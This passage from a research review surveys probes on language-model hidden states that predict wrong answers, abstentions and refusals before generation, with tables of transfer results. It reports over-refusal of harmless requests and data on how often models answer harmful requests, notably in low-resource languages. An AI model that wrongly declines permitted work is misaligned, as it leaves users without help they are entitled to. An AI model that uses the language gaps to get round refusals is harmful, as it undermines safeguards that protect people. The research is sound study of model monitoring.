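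Detectors also judge supplied answers much better than they predict a model's own mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, a detector for Qwen2 7B scored 0.957 on answers the researchers supplied but 0.688 on answers the model chose itself.

### The same test before the answer

Jafar and colleagues ran the most thorough leave-one-dataset-out test of pre-generation probes, using Gemma-3-4B. They used the 2,560 numbers in one layer's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. The test covered nine sets of medical questions, which the model answered from memory, and five reading-comprehension sets, whose prompts included a passage with the answer.

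Probes trained on a single medical dataset had an average AUROC of 0.624 on that dataset and 0.558 on the others. For reading comprehension, the average fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Transfer between individual medical datasets varied widely, with AUROCs from 0.378 to 0.808, and in 23 of the 72 pairings the transferred probe did at least as well as the probe trained on the target dataset.

Such reversals are a sign that many of the native probes were weak. One scored only 0.419 on its own dataset of questions from a patient forum. Three of the medical test sets contain only eight to ten wrong answers each, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change the AUROC by 0.10 or more.

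The researchers then trained probes on all datasets of one type except the test dataset, and compared several ways to fit them.

| Predictor | Medical questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| One training dataset, all 2,560 numbers | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| Several datasets, all 2,560 numbers | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| Several datasets, 250 numbers with the most stable separation | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| Several datasets, 250 numbers with the largest pooled separation | 0.657 | 0.807 |
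| Several datasets, 250 random numbers | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| Several datasets, 250 principal components | 0.641 | 0.778 |
| Several datasets, question text only | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| Native probe, all 2,560 numbers | 0.637 | 0.759 |

Probes trained on pooled datasets did nearly as well as probes trained on the target dataset, even though they saw no examples from it. Predictions from the question text alone were much worse, especially for reading comprehension, so the probes weren't relying only on topic and wording. The datasets in each group appear to share a signal, though it is modest for the medical questions.

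Some of the medical datasets draw on the same sources. Two of them share 29 nearly identical exam questions, so leaving out only one of the two doesn't fully separate the training and test questions. Jafar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both members of each related pair left out. The average for the four affected datasets hardly changed, from 0.577 to 0.587 with all 2,560 numbers, so the duplicates don't explain the transfer.

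A harder problem is that pooling also supplies more examples. Suppose a difference-of-means probe uses 2,560 independent numbers, and the true averages for right and wrong answers are two standard deviations apart. A perfect estimate of the direction would give an AUROC of 0.92. With 90 wrong and 235 right answers, roughly the number in one medical dataset, the error in the estimated difference would be about three times as long as the true difference. The expected AUROC would be about 0.67, even on new questions from the same dataset. Eight times as many examples would raise it to about 0.83 with no increase in variety.

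These figures are only illustrative, because the numbers in real hidden states are correlated. But they show that the rise from 0.558 to 0.627 doesn't have to come from canceling dataset-specific signals. Training on eight datasets with an eighth of the usual examples from each would separate the two explanations.

### What the random features show

Jafar and colleagues first tried to find the numbers in the hidden state that carry a transferable signal. For each number, they measured the difference between its average before wrong answers and its average before right answers, relative to how much it varied within each group. The "most stable" selection in the table favors numbers whose difference was similar in size across the training datasets. Keeping the best 250 raised the medical AUROC from 0.627 to 0.689, which may be evidence that those numbers contain a general error signal.

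The random selection makes that explanation doubtful. Ten random choices of 250 numbers gave an average AUROC of 0.678. The careful selection scored only 0.012 higher (95 percent interval −0.018 to 0.040), a difference that could easily be chance. Almost all of the improvement came from using fewer numbers, and without the random control the researchers might have credited it to the selection method.

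This works because almost any tenth of the numbers in the hidden state contains enough information about upcoming errors, so that information must be spread widely. Dropping the other numbers also leaves the probe with fewer weights to fit to noise. The full probe had 2,560 weights, about as many as it had training examples (at most about 2,600 in the medical tests).

The number of weights explains only part of the result, though. The 250 principal components, which are the combinations of numbers that vary most, gave only 0.641 on medical questions. They may mostly reflect large differences in topic or writing style, which a random selection doesn't favor. On reading comprehension, selecting the numbers with the largest pooled separation also gave higher average precision than random selection. Average precision puts more weight on the highest-scoring questions. Careful selection may therefore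 help in some settings, but much less than a comparison with the full probe would suggest.

The signs of the differences are also evidence against the simple account that each selected number tracks errors in the same way everywhere. The stability measure ignores whether a number is higher or lower before wrong answers. Among the 250 numbers selected with it for medical questions, only 10.7 percent differed in the same direction in all eight training datasets. The rest resemble the reversing signal for negated statements, where a weight that helps on one dataset hurts on another.

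Some of those reversals are probably noise. Where the model is wrong about 6 percent of the time, a training set of 325 questions has only about 20 wrong answers, too few to establish the sign of a small difference. If the signs were random and independent, fewer than 1 percent of the numbers would have the same sign in all eight datasets. The signs are somewhat consistent, but less than we would expect from a strong common direction.

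Selecting for consistent signs didn't clearly help. One such method raised agreement to 58 percent, but its medical AUROC was 0.677, the same as for numbers chosen at random. Another reached an AUROC of 0.688 with 43 percent agreement. Signs were more consistent in reading comprehension, with 83 percent agreement among the numbers chosen for the largest pooled separation. This may be why transfer was better there. The reading comprehension prompts all have the same layout, while the medical questions range from formal exams to informal forum posts.

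A second control tested V-REx, which penalizes a probe for doing much better on some training datasets than on others. In principle, this should favor signals that hold everywhere. V-REx scored 0.669 on medical questions and 0.790 on reading comprehension, both better than the ordinary full probe. But when Jafar and colleagues ran the same training procedure with the penalty set to zero, the scores were slightly higher, at 0.691 and 0.795. The gains therefore came from how the optimizer fitted the probe, including limits on step size and early stopping, rather than from the penalty.

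Both controls suggest that the ordinary full probe was poorly fitted. In all 14 tests, the tuning procedure chose the strongest available limit on the probe's weights, so an even stronger limit might have worked as well as dropping numbers. Researchers should try this before they treat a failed transfer as evidence about how a model represents its own errors.

### Between medical questions and passages

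Attempts to fit the probes better did not make them transfer between the two formats. Probes trained on all nine medical datasets had an average AUROC of 0.500 on reading comprehension, and probes trained on all five reading sets averaged 0.489 on medical questions. Selecting 250 numbers lowered the scores, as did rescaling the training states to match the spread of states in the new format.

This failure between formats is stronger evidence for separate signals than a failure between two single datasets, because each probe was trained on varied data and worked at least moderately within its own format. The 95 percent intervals reach only 0.560 for transfer one way and 0.537 for transfer the other way. If the formats do share a signal, either these probes used it very little or other signals that reverse between formats canceled it out.

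Still, the result doesn't rule out a shared direction. Adding more medical datasets can cancel signals that differ between them, but not one they all have in common. A probe could learn from all nine datasets to recognize obscure medical facts, which would help little in judging whether the model will find an answer in a passage. The tasks were also graded differently, the medical answers by another language model and the reading answers by a measure of word overlap.

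To find a direction shared across formats, researchers would need to train a probe on several formats and test it on one they had left out. Jafar and colleagues had only two formats, so they couldn't run that test. They also studied only one small model, at one layer, and transfer may improve with model size, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues.

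## Why predictors trained on trivia fail on multi-step problems

Predictors trained on trivia work on some kinds of math and fail on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted directions on trivia questions in six models. These directions scored an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on plain arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the word problems of GSM8K. The researchers suggest that models may check recalled facts and arithmetic reasoning by different internal mechanisms. But the directions worked about as well on plain arithmetic as on trivia, so a difference between facts and math can't by itself explain the failure on GSM8K.

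GSM8K problems take several steps. In one, Julie read 12 pages of a 120-page book yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the rest tomorrow. To work out that she should read 42 pages tomorrow, a model has to double 12, add the two days together, subtract the total from 120 and halve the result. At least four explanations could account for the predictors' failure on such problems, and more than one may be true.

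| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The outcome is still open when the prompt ends | Even a probe trained on word problems fails before the answer begins |
| Word problems have a signal of their own | A probe trained on math problems works before the answer and carries over to other math |
| Asking for an answer without worked steps changes what failure means | Different problems count as failures once the model can write out its steps |
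| The arithmetic set contains an easy cue | The trivia direction does much worse within a single operation, such as multiplication |

### An easy cue in the arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an arithmetic prompt with three examples: 604 minus 866, 927 plus 855, and 531 times 955. Small language models can usually add and subtract three-digit numbers without writing out any steps, but they often make mistakes when multiplying them. A probe might therefore score well just by recognizing multiplication problems.

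Suppose a third of the questions are multiplications, and the model gets every sum and difference right but only 40 percent of the products. A classifier that gives all multiplications one low score and all other questions one high score would have an AUROC of 0.92. That is higher than the AUROC of any of the six trivia directions, so they could have reached their scores without any ability to judge individual problems.

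The cue could explain why the scores are high, but not why the trivia directions put multiplication on the "wrong answer" side. A probe trained on trivia wouldn't learn to associate the word "times" with wrong answers. If the directions had separated the operations by accident, some models should have scored well below 0.5, but all six scored at least 0.78. This could still be luck, since the six models come from only three families, but Kadavath and colleagues found similar transfer with other models, which makes luck less likely. The trivia direction probably represents difficulty in general to some degree, and difficulty is unusually easy to detect in this arithmetic set. Testing the direction on multiplications alone would show how well it predicts wrong answers without the cue.

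### Answers without worked steps

The examples in the GSM8K prompt give only the final number, with no working. With this prompt, the six models solved between 10.7 and 44.3 percent of the problems, far below what such models can do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 9 percent of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 85 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 20 and 90 percent.

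Llama therefore fails 91 of every 100 problems when it answers directly, but it can solve at least 76 of those 91 with worked steps. A wrong answer under this GSM8K prompt usually means that the model couldn't do all the steps at once, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question usually means that it hasn't learned the fact.

Testing on direct answers could give even a very good predictor a low score. If Llama can solve with worked steps everything it solves directly, a yes-or-no signal that perfectly identified the problems it can solve with steps would have an AUROC of only 0.58 on the direct answers, because most of the problems marked as solvable would count as failures. For Qwen, the AUROC would be 0.56. The trivia directions scored 0.53 and 0.60 on the versions of Llama and Qwen they were tested on. A graded signal might do better than a yes-or-no one, but near-chance scores on GSM8K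 are weak evidence that the trivia direction is unrelated to mathematical ability. Repeating the test with worked steps allowed would be more informative.

The prompt doesn't fully explain the failure. A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to GSM8K, using the same prompt, classified 65 to 67 percent of answers correctly, compared with about 50 percent for the trivia direction. The end of the prompt therefore contains some information about direct answers that the trivia direction doesn't capture. Using the best layer for GSM8K, rather than for trivia, raised the trivia direction's AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68.

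### Predicting math and code before the first token

Pre-generation probes trained on math predict success fairly well when models can write out their reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at one of the last few prompt tokens, choosing the layer and token on validation data. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.78 for the 7B version. On MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, it was 0.84 and 0.83, respectively. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.78, compared with 0.60 on GSM8K for the trivia direction.

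A classifier that used only the words of the question scored 0.54 to 0.58 on GSM8K for the two math models, so the probes there were not relying on vocabulary. On MATH, the classifier scored 0.76, so the probes beat it by less.

The probes also worked on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to predict whether at least one of five attempts would pass. The AUROC was 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models, 0.81 for a small reasoning model, and 0.67 to 0.71 for the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. But the word-based classifier scored as high as 0.86 on code, so much of the probes' accuracy may come from recognizing kinds of task that small models can't do.

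In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco tested more carefully whether a probe relied on one shallow cue, prompt length. The probe scored 0.881 on LiveCodeBench tasks and still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed from the hidden states whatever prompt length could linearly predict. Length alone scored only 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. This is good evidence that length is only a small part of the signal, but it doesn't rule out topic or vocabulary, which predicted well on the same benchmark in the other study.

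Another of Di Cicco's results suggests why code failures are predictable. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of the 444 tasks on its first attempt. Di Cicco then showed the model its code and the error message and allowed up to four more attempts, but the model fixed only 20 of the failed tasks. Most of the failed tasks were apparently beyond the model's ability, and a probe could predict that kind of failure without predicting the code the model will write.

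*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) supports the same conclusion. David trained probes on the first few tokens of a model's reasoning about 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens, the AUROC was already 0.84. This isn't a pre-generation test, but four tokens are too few for the model to make real progress on a problem.

Much of that score comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85 percent of the easy ones and 32 percent of the hard ones, so a classifier given only the half each problem came from would score 0.77. Within each half, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, rising to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, and 566 responses reached that limit. A response cut off before its final answer presumably counts as wrong, so the probe may partly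 predict which solutions will be long.

Even so, these results show that a good deal of information about the outcome is already available when the prompt ends, although reasoning adds more.

### From one kind of math to another

If word problems have their own signal, a probe trained on other math should succeed where a trivia probe fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by applying pre-generation probes trained on MATH to GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K.

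| Model | Trained on MATH | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.727 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.730 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.515 | 0.640 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.710 | 0.761 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.725 | 0.629 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.692 | 0.686 |

In four of the seven cases, the MATH probe kept 80 to 89 percent of the native probe's margin above 0.5. For GPT-OSS at medium and high reasoning, it did at least as well as the native probe. It clearly failed only on the DeepSeek model. For GPT-OSS, transfer from GSM8K to MATH was weaker. Its GSM8K probes scored between 0.54 and 0.66 on MATH, where native probes scored about 0.85. GPT-OSS gets only 6 to 10 percent of GSM8K problems wrong, so those probes had few failures to train on.

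Kadavath and colleagues' retrained predictor fits this pattern, since it did better on GSM8K once its training included arithmetic and code as well as trivia. In a related experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from the middle of a model's written reasoning and copied each one into a run of the same model that had to answer directly. They then trained probes to predict from the state alone whether that run would answer correctly. For Llama, probes trained on one type of task and tested on another had average AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75 among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55 to 0.63 when either task was arithmetic.

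These results suggest that probes detect a signal that math problems share with each other more than with trivia questions. They don't show that the signal is specific to the model being probed. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own states predict its success on MATH no better than another model's states do. A probe could therefore carry over from MATH to GSM8K by detecting how hard a problem is in general.

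### Difficulty for people and for models

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, are for people and for models. Each problem has a difficulty score estimated from many students' results. They also had models attempt each problem repeatedly and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained separate linear probes on the models' pre-generation states to predict the two measures.

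The probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they match perfectly. A model's hidden state apparently contains much more information about how hard people find a problem than about how often the model will solve it.

Some of that gap comes from the measurements. The student scores are based on many results, while GPT-OSS made only five attempts at each problem, so its success rate can take only six values. If a model solved 75 percent of the problems on all five attempts, those problems would be tied, and even a perfect predictor could not score above 0.76. But predictors for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem, still reached only 0.64, so noisy success rates are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

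The probes predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did at every level of reasoning, so they picked up something besides human difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that each model encodes its own form of difficulty. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because language models could all differ from students in the same way. Testing whether one model's probe scores predict another model's failures on these problems would help show whether the difficulty is specific to each model or shared by all of them.

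### More reasoning creates a different target

GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings. Changing the setting changes which problems the model solves, even though its weights and the problems stay the same. A change of setting is therefore a separate kind of shift from a change of model or dataset.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each reasoning setting to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. The average AUROC on three math datasets fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the model's internal state before it answers. The results for individual datasets are less clear than the average.

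| Test set | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the fall in average AUROC comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 28 of them at high reasoning, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 depends on how it ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. A nonlinear probe averaged 0.76 at high reasoning, but this apparent recovery comes from the same two problems. The nonlinear probe scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

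The AMC result is stronger evidence because it comes from nearly 3,000 test problems. But the probes had only 640 AMC problems to train on, and the model's accuracy rose from 60 to 84 percent as reasoning increased. The training set would therefore contain roughly 250 failures at low reasoning and 100 at high reasoning. MATH, with 6,000 training problems, would still have almost 500 failures at high reasoning, and the probes did not get worse there. A shortage of failures could therefore explain at least part of the probes' decline on AMC. The word-based classifier also got worse on AMC, from 0.69 to 0.63, so the remaining failures may be harder to predict by any method.

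A probe can become less accurate if an operator changes the model's reasoning setting without retraining the probe. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems at low reasoning and 84 at high reasoning, including all of the first 60. A perfect predictor of the low-reasoning outcomes would have an AUROC of only 0.86 at the high setting. It would flag 40 problems as likely failures, but the model would now solve 24 of them. Improving the old probe would not fix this, because its labels record which problems the model solved at low reasoning.

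The length of a model's reasoning isn't a good substitute for a probe that predicts whether the model will succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. As reasoning increased, the correlation between how hard people find a problem and how hard the probes predicted it would be for GPT-OSS fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

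### Between math, code and science

As of December 2026, apparently no one has published a test of whether a pre-generation correctness probe on a frozen model transfers between math, code and science. Lugoloobi and colleagues had suitable data for math and code but say they did not test transfer between them.

The closest result comes from *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), which retrained models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. The training rewarded a model when its choice matched its earlier record of success on that problem. On math, the trained versions of two small Qwen3 models reached macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the two choices) of 0.84 and 0.85, while probes on the original models reached 0.70 and 0.71. The same training also raised macro-F1 on code, from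 0.36 to 0.64 in one case and from 0.41 to 0.63 in another, with no further training on code.

The trained models usually wrote about 150 tokens before deciding, enough to begin working on a problem. But versions that gave their decision first did about as well, so the method probably doesn't depend on the extra writing. As with P(IK), this evidence comes from retrained models rather than frozen ones.

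Two other studies test probes at a later point in the model's response. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that read a model's reasoning and predict which of four options it will choose, not whether that choice is correct. After training on general exam questions, they identified the choice on difficult science questions 68 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS. Jafar and colleagues also describe a study by Duan (2026) that transferred correctness probes among seven datasets in three model families. The probes transferred better between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types, but they read a marker that the model generates just before its answer, when it may already have solved most of the problem.

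## Is there a general refusal signal, and is it the failure signal?

If the same signal appeared before abstentions (declining for lack of knowledge), safety refusals and wrong answers, developers could train a probe on refusals, which are easy to recognize, and use it to predict mistakes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction gives some reason to expect this, since the questions that got an "I don't know" scored lowest on it.

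### Three things a refusal probe may detect

Developers often train a "refusal probe" on harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. It may learn to detect that a request is harmful, or that the model is about to decline. On those prompts the two nearly always go together, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe detects. A probe trained on unanswerable questions has a similar problem, because it may detect that the model lacks the answer or that the model will admit it. Only a mix of prompts like this one can separate the three:

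| Prompt and response | Harmful request | Model declines | Model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, declined | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless request, declined by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Harmful request, answered | Yes | No | No |
| Unanswerable question, declined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanswerable question, made-up answer | No | No | Yes |

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give two examples of harmless requests that models wrongly decline: translating text with sensitive phrasing, and judging the sentiment of an inflammatory passage. Models also often answer harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models complied with 21 percent of the requests in its tests, ranging from 8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 38 percent for Qwen3-32B. They declined 95 percent of requests about violent crimes but only 47 percent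 of requests for specialized advice. As an example of missing knowledge, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist.

### Harmful requests and coming refusals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions in a model's hidden states. Shifting the states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how the models classified the request. The paper also describes cases where a model refused an instruction that its hidden state marked as harmless.

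A screener for harmful prompts can be a poor predictor of refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model would refuse a prompt before letting it answer with more randomness. Two existing screeners for harmful prompts, one of them a probe on the model's own state at the last prompt token, flagged up to 77 percent of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered. Howard and colleagues instead trained a pre-generation probe on the model's own refusals. Their system skipped very few prompts that the model would have answered. However, it relied on the probe only when the score was extreme and otherwise checked the first words of a trial answer, so the result doesn't measure the probe alone.

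Refusals are easy to predict when a request is clearly safe or clearly harmful, and much harder in between. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four large models whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. The study tested self-reports rather than probes. Across all 300 requests, the models' predictions separated refusals from answers by 2.4 to 3.5 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99. For requests that a model refused in some phrasings and answered in others, the separation fell to between 0.5 and 2.1, or an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.93. No predictor could be perfect on those requests, because the behavior varies. Models refused 57 percent of the requests that Gondil had labeled "likely harmful" and almost none of those labeled "borderline". A test set that leaves out requests near the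 line between refusing and answering will make any refusal probe look better than it is.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction largely governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* later reported that several independent directions, and even cones of directions, control safety refusal.

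*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven categories of refusal and other non-compliance, including unsafe requests, incomplete requests and harmless requests that models decline by mistake. Each category had its own direction in the hidden states, but shifting the states along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model declined, both when it should and when it shouldn't. Directions at different angles can therefore control the same behavior, which is another reason not to infer separate signals from angles alone.

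Translation is a harder test because it changes the words but not the request. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 languages and found that their refusal directions were roughly parallel. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B, and only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The table also gives silhouette scores, which are near 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form two clean groups and near 0 when the groups overlap.

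| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Ivanova, like most researchers, computed these directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The resulting direction reflects both harm and refusal in English, but it can hardly reflect refusal in Tajik, where the model answers nearly every harmful request. A probe trained on English refusals might therefore correctly recognize harm in a Tajik prompt but wrongly predict that the model will refuse.

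Such a probe might still recognize harm despite the low silhouette scores, because it needs only one direction along which the groups differ, while the score depends on distances across the whole hidden state. Machine translation may also have made the Bashkir and Tajik prompts less clear. Ivanova reviewed them, but with a background in Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Measuring an English-trained probe's AUROC in each language would be more informative.

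### Safety refusal and abstention

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the two kinds of refusal share a signal, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. Each set has an unsafe prompt, a prompt about something invented or unsupported, and a control for each that the model should answer. In a typical template, "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", only the target changes.

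Son and colleagues used the hidden state at the last prompt token to compute one direction from the unsafe prompts and their controls, and another from the unanswerable prompts and their controls. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. They also trained a probe on each kind of prompt and tested it on the other. The table gives accuracy for three of the models, where guessing gives 0.5. The other three, which are versions with extra refusal training, had similar results.

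| Model | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on abstention | Abstention probe on abstention | Abstention probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.947 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.962 | 0.580 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.962 | 0.586 |

The safety probes did about as well on abstention as on safety, but the abstention probes did poorly on safety. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal depends more on a shared refusal signal, while abstention depends more on a signal of its own.

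Part of this asymmetry arises simply because abstention prompts are easier to separate from their controls than safety prompts are from theirs. If the states form two round clouds whose centers are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$. Llama's native accuracies then correspond to gaps of 3.2 standard deviations for abstention and 1.8 for safety. A probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.794 with the right one, as in Llama, would keep 79 percent of either gap. Its expected accuracy would be 0.90 on abstention and 0.76 on safety, which accounts for about half of the observed difference. The rest could come from cues specific to invented names, or from a misplaced threshold, which would affect the accuracies reported here but not AUROCs.

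The choice of prompts may also exaggerate the overlap. All the topics, such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse, can lead to safety refusals. A request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist may still resemble a privacy violation. Son and colleagues also kept only unsafe prompts that all six models refused, so their safety probe could be detecting harm, refusal or both.

Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, using 64 pairs of prompts for each. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions with the same number of dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so even these low values suggest that the three directions share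 something.

Several differences in method widen the gap between the two studies' results. Son and colleagues report the layer with the highest cosine, which raises the measured overlap. Itai and colleagues compare directions taken from different layers, each chosen for its effect on behavior, which probably lowers it. Their prompts also differ more between categories. Missing knowledge comes from trivia-style questions about invented things, while a typical harmful pair contrasts a tutorial on picking a lock with one on planning meals. The direction for harm may therefore include a good deal about subject matter. A small sample also adds noise to each direction, which lowers the cosine.

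Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used three kinds of unanswerable questions: questions about passages that lack the answer, unsolvable math problems and questions with false premises. In each of three models, they found a direction in the hidden states for each kind of question, then extracted the component that the three directions had most in common. Shifting the hidden states along this component made the models abstain on 88 to 93 percent of answerable trivia questions, although they had used no trivia questions to compute it.

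This shared abstention direction was only partly aligned with the safety-refusal direction, and the two produced differently worded responses. Lim and colleagues asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When shifted along the abstention direction, Llama 3.1 said no such person was on record. When shifted equally far along the safety direction, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Cleopatra did have children with both men, so the abstention direction apparently made the model treat a sound question as flawed, which is not quite the same as making it recognize a gap in its knowledge.

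Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared safety-refusal and abstention directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. According to Lim and colleagues, it found that the two behaviors don't share a dominant direction. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) compared training updates instead of hidden states. In Qwen3-4B, the weight changes that would encourage abstention and those that would encourage safety refusal had a cosine of −0.03. This is weak evidence about probes, because two behaviors can depend on different weights and still produce a common signal in the hidden state.

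Most of this evidence is consistent with a partly shared refusal signal whose apparent size depends on the prompts, but it doesn't yet connect that signal to mistakes. Son and colleagues excluded unanswerable prompts that any of their models answered anyway, which are the prompts that matter most for predicting made-up answers.

### Coming abstentions and coming made-up answers

Kazei tested that difference directly, with pre-generation probes on three small models. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 concern events after the training data ends. The set includes obscure questions because a probe could otherwise predict failure just by detecting a recent date.

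Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that use only the prompt, to account for what can be predicted from the question alone. On ConfabQA, the probes and classifiers had to predict whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly. On the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA, they had to distinguish abstentions from all other answers, with equal numbers of each.

| Model | Questions | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe | Margin (points) |
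|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ConfabQA | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ConfabQA | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ConfabQA | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 66.0% | 84.5% | +18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64.8% | 90.2% | +25.4 |

Llama's small margin on ConfabQA is to be expected, because it abstained in 92 percent of the cases where it failed to give a correct answer. That left few wrong answers to separate from abstentions, and a recent date was enough to identify most of the abstentions. The Qwen result is less secure than it looks, because Qwen graded its own answers. When Kazei used labels from a stricter grader with web access, the margin over a classifier based on the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. Still, the hidden states do seem to contain information about coming abstentions that the question's wording doesn't reveal.

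In Qwen, that information is mostly about how the answer will begin. Its abstentions nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for possible next words, the ten highest were all forms of "as". Kazei then shifted the hidden state along that direction for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. At a suitable strength, 97 percent of the new answers opened with typical abstention wording, but only 30 percent were abstentions. Forcing the answer to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, made Qwen abstain on 37 percent.

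Kazei located the abstention direction in two other ways. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. One of those directions was active before every abstention. The second searched directly for the direction that most increased the probability of an abstention opening. These two directions and the probe's are 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet a shift along any of them produces the same openings. The probe's and the autoencoder's directions are 81 degrees apart but sort the questions almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.895.

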